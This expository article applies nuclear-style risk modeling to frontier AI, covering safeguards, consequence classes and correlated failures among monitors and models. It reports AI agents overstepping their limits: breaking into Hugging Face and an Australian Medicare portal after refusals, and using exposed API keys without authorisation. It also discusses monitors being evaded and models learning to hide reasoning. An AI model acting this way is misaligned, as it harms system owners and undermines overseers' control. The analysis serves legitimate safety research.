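Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away information or access. AI can make these messages more convincing, tailor them to individuals and send more of them, but it can also help defenders detect them. The analyst turns these effects into measurable variables and updates the probabilities with evidence from benchmarks, red teams and real incidents. Jackson and colleagues show how to estimate the risk this way, but they don't propose a specific limit on it.

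The method is difficult to use because it requires so many probabilities. A variable with ten causes that are each present or absent needs a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and there will be no data for most of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a later workshop report (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), lists scale and the difficulty of getting good estimates from experts as limits of the method. An analyst can keep the network manageable by leaving out arrows, but each missing arrow is a claim that one variable does not directly affect another.

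### OpenAI's three safeguards

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its guidelines concern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

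The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training makes a harmful action less likely, containment limits what the model can reach if it attempts one, and monitoring lets people or software stop the action.

OpenAI does not appear to treat alignment training, monitoring and containment as independent. It recommends that the automated graders used in training not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because letting them see it could teach the model to hide things from the monitors that read it. Alignment training can therefore make monitoring worse. OpenAI also recommends testing containment against versions of the model taken from the training run. This measures the right conditional probability, the chance that containment fails against the model it has to hold.

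OpenAI's later post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explicitly links training to monitoring. It says that monitoring depends on how clearly a model's reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour, which OpenAI measures during training and again before deployment. OpenAI also assesses whether its protections are sufficient when combined. This avoids multiplying separate failure rates, but reviewers still have to judge how likely the protections are to fail together.

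The safeguards also depend on each other's timing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together these periods add up to an hour, during which containment may have to limit the damage unless something else stops the model sooner. The September guidelines also recommend software that pauses a training run automatically, which would shorten that period.

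### The proposals and the nuclear levels

The table compares these proposals with the three levels. The matches are approximate, since only the nuclear method was designed around them.

| Proposal | Closest to Level 1 | Closest to Level 2 | Closest to Level 3 | What passes between stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear assessment | Initial fault to core damage | Core damage to release | Release to deaths and costs | Plant damage state, then release category |
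| Clymer and colleagues | Novices make attempts | They get past safeguards and succeed | Average damage per success | Curve of requests against time, then probability of success |
| Murray and colleagues | Attackers make attempts | They succeed at each step | Damage per success | Frequency, then probability of success |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Hazards from aspects of the system | Pathways to harm | Severity band | Scenarios, with estimates in bands |
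| Jackson and colleagues | Attacker behaviour | Countermeasures | Outcomes for victims | Conditional probabilities |
| *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* | Training leaves an error rate | The rate holds in deployment | No unacceptable outcome at that rate | Error rate |
| OpenAI | Alignment training | Containment and monitoring | Outside the three safeguards | Evidence about alignment and monitoring |

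Neither Clymer and colleagues' misuse case nor the debate sketch's four claims include an explicit counterpart of a plant damage state. In the Surry blackout, that label recorded which systems had stopped and what each needed to restart. The red team's curve is probably the closest match, because one team can produce it and another can use it to calculate harm. But it records how long the safeguards delayed a user and gives little information about what could still stop that user afterwards.

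Murray and colleagues' formula passes only the probability of success from the chain of attack steps to the damage estimate. A fuller interface state for misuse might record whether other people can reuse the method, whether the developer has noticed it, and whether the user's account is still active. For an AI agent that has escaped its sandbox, it might record whether the logs are still complete and whether staff can still shut the agent down. A Bayesian network could represent this information as variables.

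### The dispute over numbers

Most developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do. Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only a source of risk, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and against what target. They also argue that numerical predictions are easier to check than verbal ones. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in cyber damage and no increase appears, the modelers have to explain why, but a prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to prove wrong.

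Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that safety cases cannot replace risk modeling, because safety cases don't try to cover every scenario or estimate how likely and severe each one is. They want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases. They suggest one arrangement in which developers would build the models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They also criticize published attempts to quantify AI risk for tending to overlook dependence between events.

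Touzet and colleagues surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that every sector combines probabilities with fixed requirements. AI developers can offer few fixed guarantees because they cannot derive a model's behaviour from its design. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for more research into AI systems that can be proved safe.

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for relying too heavily on tests at deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the safety argument. They also find a safety case that cites evidence for its claim of no risk from new kinds of cyberattack without explaining why that evidence is enough. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, likewise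 find that new AI safety practices often conflict with established risk management.

Feakins and colleagues want every safety case to rest on a proper assessment of hazards and risks, which is close to what Touzet and colleagues propose, so the two groups disagree less than they seem to. The sharper disagreement is with critics who doubt that safety cases help at all. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is the purpose of a safety case.

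Some AI proposals partly meet Feakins and colleagues' criticism. Clymer and his co-authors said in 2024 that their framework could also inform decisions about whether to continue training. The 2025 misuse case includes tests throughout deployment, and OpenAI's guidelines apply before deployment. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues object to separate cases for parts of a model's development. OpenAI's later post covers training, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

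Assigning probabilities to the claims in a safety case raises a separate problem. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it, and that simple ways to combine the probabilities assume the claims are independent. If a case needs 20 independent claims to be true and its author is 99% sure of each, the probability that all 20 are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Without assuming independence, that probability could be anywhere from 80% to 99%.

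Assuming independence is therefore fairly cautious for a list of claims that must all be true, but dangerous for barriers that back each other up. In the earlier example of six barriers that each fail one time in ten, the chance that all six fail could be as high as one in ten, which is 100,000 times higher than if they failed independently.

Even an 82% chance that all 20 claims are true can be too low to meet a very strict limit. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the limit is a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the chance of such an event is one in 1,000 per year when any claim is false, the 18% chance of a false claim contributes about 0.00018 per year. That is 1,800 times the limit, however safe the system is when the argument is correct.

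Murray and colleagues accept that the problem partly affects their own method, but they believe that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation can still support confident conclusions, such as 90% confidence that annual damage will exceed $1 billion. That confidence is justified only if the scenarios are complete enough and the experts' ranges are wide enough, because the simulated total reflects only the uncertainty included in the inputs.

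Clymer and colleagues make a more modest case for using numbers. They call their uplift model a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs, but think it is still usually better than having no model. Cautious estimates can compensate for the uncertainty, but overly cautious ones will keep raising false alarms and may lead a developer to restrict a useful system unnecessarily. They advise particular care when the conclusion depends on details of the model. In the example with 100 novices, the estimate was 0.5 successes per year. A developer whose limit was two could tolerate a large error in that estimate, but one whose limit was 0.6 could not.

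Developers may have to choose a method before researchers settle these questions. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act calls for providers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods for estimating and modelling risk. According to Jackson and colleagues' workshop report, the code does not define the term and experts have not agreed on what it means.

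## What consequence classes for AI incidents could look like

An AI consequence class, like a release category in nuclear safety, would describe the situation after the safeguards have failed, in enough detail to estimate the harm. Developers and governments already sort AI models by what they can do and AI harms by how bad they are, but neither kind of category is a consequence class in this sense.

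### Capability levels and harm thresholds

Capability levels describe a model before anything has gone wrong. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. Developers assign these levels largely by testing the model. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says its tests cover chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks, as well as a model's ability to act autonomously.

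Estimating the harm a capability could cause takes much more work. Murray and colleagues cite research that starts from a hypothetical finding, such as AI raising the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points. The researchers then estimate how much this would raise the probability of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic. That estimate depends partly on how many people acting alone would want to start one, which no test of the model can measure.

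Harm thresholds describe the other end of the sequence. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the threshold for "severe harm" much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In the European Union's code of practice, most deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm, such as a death, but one covers serious cybersecurity breaches, whatever harm follows. These breaches include theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

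Lawmakers have said more about which harms developers should avoid than about how to predict them. Jackson and colleagues' workshop report notes that SB 53 and the EU code both call for risk assessments but leave the method largely undefined.

A harm threshold cannot fill this gap because, like ONR's dose bands, it sorts accidents by the harm model's result. Suppose a company discovers this morning that someone has stolen the weights of one of its models, and so far nobody has died. Whether the theft will eventually exceed SB 53's threshold depends on what the thieves do over the next few years, which the harm model is used to predict. But the company can already find out which model the thieves took and whether they still have access to its network.

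Aviation has a useful consequence class. Murray and colleagues cite an American rule that failures that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing" must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. An engineer can decide which failures belong in this class without knowing how many passengers are on board, and someone else can account for the passengers later.

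| | What it describes | When someone can know it | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | What a model could do | Before any incident | Radioactive material in the core |
| Consequence class | What got past the safeguards, and in what circumstances | Once the safeguards have failed | Release category |
| Harm threshold | Deaths, injuries or losses | After the harm, or once a harm model predicts it | ONR's dose bands |

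Capability levels can still contribute to a consequence class, much as the contents of the core did at Surry. For example, the description of a model's theft would include the model's capability level.

### Six candidate descriptors

AI developers and regulators have no standard set of features for describing an incident as input to a harm model. Six candidates are what was lost or released, who holds it, how many systems are involved, whether anyone can reverse the damage, how soon someone noticed, and whether an actor is still active. A good feature must affect the harm, and investigators must be able to establish it without calculating the harm first.

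Ordinary data breaches show why the description of what was lost needs some detail. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several large ones in Australia. A breach at the online retailer MyDeal exposed the email addresses, phone numbers and delivery addresses of about 2.2 million customers. One at Origin Energy exposed the card and bank details of around 900,000. The MyDeal breach was worse by number of customers, but a thief can probably do more damage with bank details. The Surry analysts weighted isotopes because they also differ in how much harm they can do.

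The breaches also differ in how reversible they are. A bank can cancel a stolen card within minutes, but a medical history can't be replaced after a breach like the one at Medibank, a health insurer that lost health claims data on around 9.7 million people.

Some of the other candidates have precedents. Murray and colleagues describe a framework by the AI risk researcher Ze Shen Chin that characterises risks along seven dimensions, including intent, competency and reach. Intent and competency would help describe whoever holds stolen data or a stolen model, and reach is close to the number of systems involved. The framework maps how risks develop, so using its dimensions to sort incidents would be a new application.

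OpenAI already publishes some of the relevant information. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI released on 16 September 2026, sets out how the company will disclose unintended behaviour by its models. Each report will include what happened, any harms and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

OpenAI also sorts these cases into three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. These tracks suit their purpose but could not serve as consequence classes, because how hard an incident is to investigate doesn't determine how much harm it causes. Investigators also ask whether the behaviour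 affected anyone outside the company, which is a start on measuring reach.

Six descriptors with three values each would give 3⁶ = 729 classes, compared with 52 at Surry. Many combinations would never occur, and analysts could merge others that lead to similar harm. But the Surry analysts could tell which releases were similar because they had a working harm model to test them on. No such model exists for most AI incidents, so analysts would at first have to rely on judgment to merge classes.

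### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had told it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

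The agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through its public interface without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or set up ongoing access.

This incident was small when judged by its final harm. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said that the portal held only aggregated data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Ziosi and colleagues favour a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, and this incident would rank very low on severity.

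The government still treated it as serious and accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans a new AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting. The other descriptors help explain why. The agent had got around explicit refusals, and the government's own systems had not detected it.

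The incident also shows that "how soon someone noticed" is too vague. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, after 54 days, and took 30 more days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency's security staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. During the month before the email, the people who could fix the portal did not know about the breach, and anyone else could have found the same way in. A useful descriptor would record when someone who could limit the damage found out.

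The number of systems affected is also uncertain. TechRadar reported that three other government systems might have been affected, and UA.News reported that the agent gained access to data from them. But in BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, officials say the agent only had authorised access to public information on the other three sites. The count could therefore be one or four, and an analyst would have to assign a probability to each.

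The same applies to whether an actor is still active, since finding no evidence of ongoing access does not rule it out. Take an invented breach that costs $1 million if the intruder has gone and $100 million if the intruder still has access. If investigators are 95% sure that the intruder has gone, the expected cost is:

0.95 × $1 million + 0.05 × $100 million = $5.95 million

The unlikely possibility accounts for 84% of the total. An analyst who simply recorded "no longer active" would put the cost at $1 million.

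### Stolen weights and a repeated error

The table compares the Medicare incident with two hypothetical cases. In one, a thief copies the weights of a capable model. In the other, an automated system wrongly refuses payments to thousands of people.

| Descriptor | Medicare portal | Stolen weights | Repeated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was lost or released | Internal files and settings | A full copy of the model | Payments that people were owed |
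| Who holds it | Presumably only OpenAI | An unknown thief | Nobody outside the organisation |
| Systems involved | One, possibly four | One company, then whatever the thief attacks | One system that serves thousands of people |
| Reversible? | Mostly, once the agency fixes the portal | No, since the owner cannot recall copies | Partly |
| How soon noticed | 54 days by OpenAI, 12 weeks by the agency | Perhaps never | Days to months |
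| Actor still active? | No evidence of it | Yes | No, but the errors continue until someone stops them |

The descriptors clearly separate these three cases, but they are less good at separating incidents within each column. If the first descriptor were only "non-public files from a health system", the Medicare incident could share a class with the 2024 breach at MediSecure, an electronic prescription service. That breach exposed the personal and health information of around 12.9 million people, and the company eventually went into administration. Adding more detail about the files to the descriptor would put the two incidents in different classes.

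Extra detail is harder to get when weights are stolen. Suppose two gangs steal copies of the same model. One uses its copy to run a cheap chatbot service and does $10 million of damage to the owner's business. The other removes the model's safeguards and uses it in cyberattacks that cost $10 billion. The day after each theft, the owner might give the same answers for all six descriptors. If such thefts happen once in 50 years, the error bound for the class (frequency times the spread in harm) is about $200 million per year.

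Recording the thief's intent and competency, as in Chin's dimensions, would distinguish the two gangs, but the owner may not know who the thief is. An analyst can then only estimate how likely each kind of thief is. Those estimates would have to change with the model's defences, because better security might keep out the chatbot gang and leave only the most capable thieves. The average harm per theft would then rise even as thefts became rarer.

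Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money back from welfare recipients, is a real example of repeated errors. It calculated what people had been entitled to by averaging their annual income across the year, although many had earned it unevenly. Information Age's *govt agencies fall short on automation transparency* quotes a commissioner's finding that Robodebt "relied heavily" on automated decisions for this averaging.

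The time until someone notices the fault matters most. If a system wrongly refuses 200 payments a day, it makes 2,000 errors in ten days and 36,000 in 180 days. Delay also makes the damage harder to reverse. An agency that finds the fault within ten days can pay what it owes and apologise. After six months, some of the people affected may have lost their homes, and a late payment would not get those homes back. The class "payments refused, money recoverable" is therefore too broad unless it also specifies how long people went without the money.

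The class would also be too broad if it ignored who was waiting for the payment. The same number of refusals could delay refunds for late parcels or funding for urgent medical treatment. An agency usually knows what the payments were for, so it can record this much more easily than the intentions of an unknown thief.

### Actors that can choose their targets

The largest difference from a nuclear release concerns what happens after the barrier fails. The wind does not depend on what is in the radioactive cloud or on where people have taken shelter. The harm model at Surry could therefore use the same mixture of weather for every release. In symbols:

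P(weather | release) = P(weather)

People respond to a release of hazardous material mostly by evacuating, which reduces the harm. An attacker who has stolen a model chooses targets according to what the model can do and which defences are weak. An AI agent pursuing its task can do something similar.

Suppose there are ten possible targets. An attack would cost $50 million if it hit the first, $42 million if it hit the second, and $1 million if it hit any of the other eight. If chance decides which target is hit, as with wind damage, the average loss is $10 million. An attacker who knows the values and wants to do as much damage as possible will pick the first and cause a loss of $50 million.

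Whether harm comes from chance or from an attacker also affects how much protection reduces it. If the defenders make the first target completely safe, the average loss from chance falls by half, from $10 million to $5 million. An attacker would move on to the second target, so the loss from an attack falls only from $50 million to $42 million. A harm model that treated attacks as chance events would understate the loss and overstate the proportion of it that the defence prevents.

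The Medicare agent changed targets in this way when it failed at the Institute of Health and Welfare and turned to Services Australia. It had not yet broken in anywhere, but breaking in would not have prevented it from moving on again. In a related case from OpenAI's September reports, a model that needed earnings figures searched for exposed API keys, the codes that give software access to a service, and used them without authorisation. The keys gave it a new way to continue. The same thing happened on a much larger scale when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

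Jackson and colleagues raise the same difficulty in their workshop report about existing methods for measuring cybersecurity risk. These methods were designed for human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and do not account for AI systems that act as attackers themselves. Human attackers also choose targets, but analysts have years of records on what human criminals usually do and much less information on what an AI agent will do after it gets past a barrier.

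Release categories still have some use for AI, because many AI incidents have no active actor. If a model accidentally publishes a customer database once and then stops, the amount of data is fixed and the model does not choose how it is used. Criminals may choose whom to defraud with the data, but if there are many of them, their combined behaviour may be regular enough to predict from earlier breaches, much as forecasters use weather records to predict the wind. Such an incident could reasonably share a class with others that exposed similar data. A repeated error fits the nuclear pattern even better, because nobody is looking for victims and the errors follow a rule that investigators can read.

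Averages from ordinary fraud are a less reliable guide to the harm from a data leak if a single capable group holds the data. The group might blackmail a few politicians with their medical records, a harm those averages would miss. A one-off leak can therefore begin like a nuclear release, with no one directing the harm, and later be exploited deliberately.

Analysts should therefore probably sort incidents first by whether anyone, human or AI, can still choose what happens next. If nobody can, the average harm for the class may be a good enough estimate. Otherwise, the class describes only the starting position of whoever can still choose, and the harm model also has to cover what they try next and how quickly someone stops them.

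## Failures that share a cause

Two barriers can fail from the same cause even if neither failure causes the other. Engineers call these common cause failures. At Surry, one loss of power stopped both the core cooling and the containment sprays. In the invented example of an AI agent, one gap in the activity log weakened both containment and response. An attacker has good reason to look for a shared weakness, since it may be easier to exploit than two separate ones.

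### Four kinds of shared cause

Analysts treat different shared causes in different ways:

| Shared cause | Example at a plant | Possible example around an AI agent | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support system | A power cut stops pumps and sprays | Two safeguards read the same activity log | Put the support system in both fault trees |
| Design or maintenance fault | A technician sets two sensors wrongly in the same way | The agent and its monitor come from the same base model | Estimate the share of failures that affect both |
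| External event | A tsunami floods several backup generators, as at Fukushima | Someone publishes a jailbreak that works on several models | Make the event an initiating event in its own right |
| One person's successive errors | An operator misreads a procedure and gets two steps wrong | A reviewer wrongly dismisses one alert and then the next | Raise the probability of the second error |

A shared support system is the easiest to handle because it appears on the engineering drawings, so the analyst knows to include it.

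A shared design fault is harder to account for, because an engineer who knew about it would probably have fixed it. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because all three parts of a triply redundant system were vulnerable to the same mode of vibration.

### The beta factor

Even if analysts can't name the faults that two similar machines share, they can estimate how much those faults matter. The simplest method uses the beta factor, β, which is the share of one machine's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other. If each machine fails with probability Q, it fails for a shared reason with probability βQ and for a reason of its own with probability (1 − β)Q. The probability that both fail is then:

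Q₂ = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

In the Surry example, each diesel generator failed to start with probability 0.0133. With an illustrative β of 0.05, the probability that two such diesels both fail is:

0.05 × 0.0133 + (0.95 × 0.0133)² ≈ 0.000665 + 0.000160 ≈ 0.00082

If the two diesels failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.0133², or about 0.00018. Shared causes account for only one in 20 of each diesel's failures, but about four in five double failures.

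As machines become more reliable, shared causes account for a larger share of double failures. If engineers cut Q to a tenth of its value and β stays the same, double failures become only about 12 times rarer, not the 100 times that an analyst who assumed independence would expect. Adding a third diesel instead helps even less. If the shared cause disables all three, the chance of losing every diesel falls only from 0.00082 to 0.00067.

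β can be estimated from operating records for diesels, but AI developers have few comparable records for their safeguards. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and reviewers can only say that β is between 0.01 and 0.2, the probability of a double failure could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.002. Records of accidental failures would also be a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because attackers look for whatever the safeguards have in common.

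### One person's successive errors

People also make mistakes that go together. An operator who has misunderstood the state of a plant may take several wrong actions for the same reason. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), whose handbook dates from 1983, has five levels of dependence between one error and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula:

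P(second error | first error) = a + (1 − a)k

Here k is the probability of the second error on its own, and a is the degree of dependence. For k = 0.01, and the same probability for the first error, the levels give:

| Level | a | Second error, given the first | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
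| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Even low dependence makes the second error six times as likely. It also limits how much a careful second step can help, because the second error follows the first at least 5% of the time, however small k is. The beta factor has nearly the same effect, since the second diesel fails with a probability of at least β once the first has failed.

According to Yang and Park, the handbook documented no technical reason for its degrees of dependence and recommended revising them as data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

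Yang and Park tried to estimate a from the errors of students running a simplified reactor simulator. In eight example pairs of actions, the estimates ran from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's low and moderate levels. The two pairs at 100% were consecutive steps on the same page of the procedure, using the same part of the display. But each estimate depends on only one or two double errors (both actions wrong) among 12 to 16 students, and one of the 100% figures comes from a single student. All eight pairs had at least one double error, and a pair with none would have given an estimate of zero. The results suggest that dependence varies widely, but they are too sparse to replace THERP's values, and Yang and Park call them preliminary.

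With IDHEAS-DEP, newer guidance from the NRC, analysts look more closely at the reason for the dependence. They first identify how two human errors are related, and can then model how the first changes the context for the second. This is more useful when procedures change. For example, adding a second reviewer might remove most of the dependence if two alerts about an AI agent would otherwise go to one tired reviewer, but if the agent's explanation is misleading, the second reviewer may believe it too.

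### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so running both gives no protection against them. N-version programming is meant to solve this by having several teams write the program separately from one specification. The computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer.

Developing software versions separately doesn't make their failures independent. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why with a probability model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the model's key idea is that some inputs are more difficult than others.

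Let θ(x) be the probability that a version written by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure probability of a single version. If two teams work separately, both versions fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the probability that both versions fail is greater than p², even if the teams never communicate.

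Suppose 99% of inputs are easy, with a failure probability of 0.001, and 1% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.5. A single version fails with probability:

p = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0060

Squaring this gives about 0.000036. The true probability that two versions both fail is:

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

This is about 70 times higher. Nearly all the double failures happen on the hard inputs, which have the same role as the missing log entries in the AI agent example.

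A majority vote among three versions hardly helps here, because the probability that at least two of the three fail is about 0.0050, compared with 0.0060 for one version. If more than half of all versions failed on the hard inputs, voting would make failure on those inputs more likely, because the failing versions would usually be the majority. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition for when several versions are better than one.

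Teams with different methods might do better than this, because they may find different inputs hard. The extra term is then the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be zero or even negative. This benefit depends on the methods having different weaknesses, which putting the teams in separate offices doesn't guarantee.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence directly. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

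Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Two of those inputs each made eight programs fail.

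Four programmers made the subtle mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two cases when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, but the first program failed every time the second did. In the preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities.

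The extra versions still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for a group of three, an improvement of roughly 18 times. If the versions had failed independently, the individual failure rates would imply an improvement of more than 600 times. A safety case that claimed the larger figure would overstate the benefit more than thirtyfold.

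The reply was mainly to Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. They objected that the programs were small, that students had written them as coursework, and that the development process and testing were inadequate. They pointed to a UCLA experiment with six versions of a flight control program, in which the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

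Knight and Leveson replied that researchers should count shared failures rather than identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a voting system has to cope with the failures whatever their cause. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. They also argued that the team's 64-page specification had fixed so much of the design that the six versions were nearly the same program.

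A later NASA experiment supports Knight and Leveson. Four universities produced 20 versions of one program, and according to the reply, the researchers also rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, both co-wrote the resulting paper, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991).

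Better development methods might still reduce the number of shared failures, as the critics believed, but showing this would take a separate controlled experiment, and Knight and Leveson knew of none. They concluded only that independence did not hold for this program, and that other programs might differ.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that software versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. Debugging can make each version more reliable, but it may also make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this trade-off. Similarly, a developer who tunes two AI safeguards against the same list of attacks might leave both weak against attacks missing from the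 list.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

The main obstacle to N-version programming used to be the cost of writing a program several times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models write code cheaply. Developers also use one model to check another's work. Both practices depend on the models making different mistakes.

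*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

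Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying a monitor from a different company may therefore add less diversity than a developer expects.

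These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't give the probability that both are wrong. They do show why a majority vote can fail, since two models that give the same wrong answer outvote a correct third. If the wrong answers were scattered, two wrong models would often disagree, and the correct one might at least raise a doubt.

The same problem affects grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it would have missed.

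*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 when questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data were excluded. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

When three forecasters have equally large errors with pairwise correlation r, the error variance of their average forecast is (1 + 2r) ÷ 3 times that of a single forecast. That is 85% when r = 0.77, 47% when r = 0.2, and 33% when the forecasters are independent.

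Some of this correlation probably comes from the questions, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough. Both papers also tested models that are now old. Still, Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect better models to fail more independently.

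### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers often combine several techniques to make a model behave as intended, hoping that if one fails, another will work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions. They compare seven:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** rewards answers that people prefer.
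- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF)** uses a model's judgments instead, based on written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** trains a capable model on the imperfect judgments of a weaker supervisor.
- **Debate** rewards the model that convinces a judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
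- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the result.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals.

Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions that could defeat a technique:

| Condition | Techniques at risk |
|---|---|
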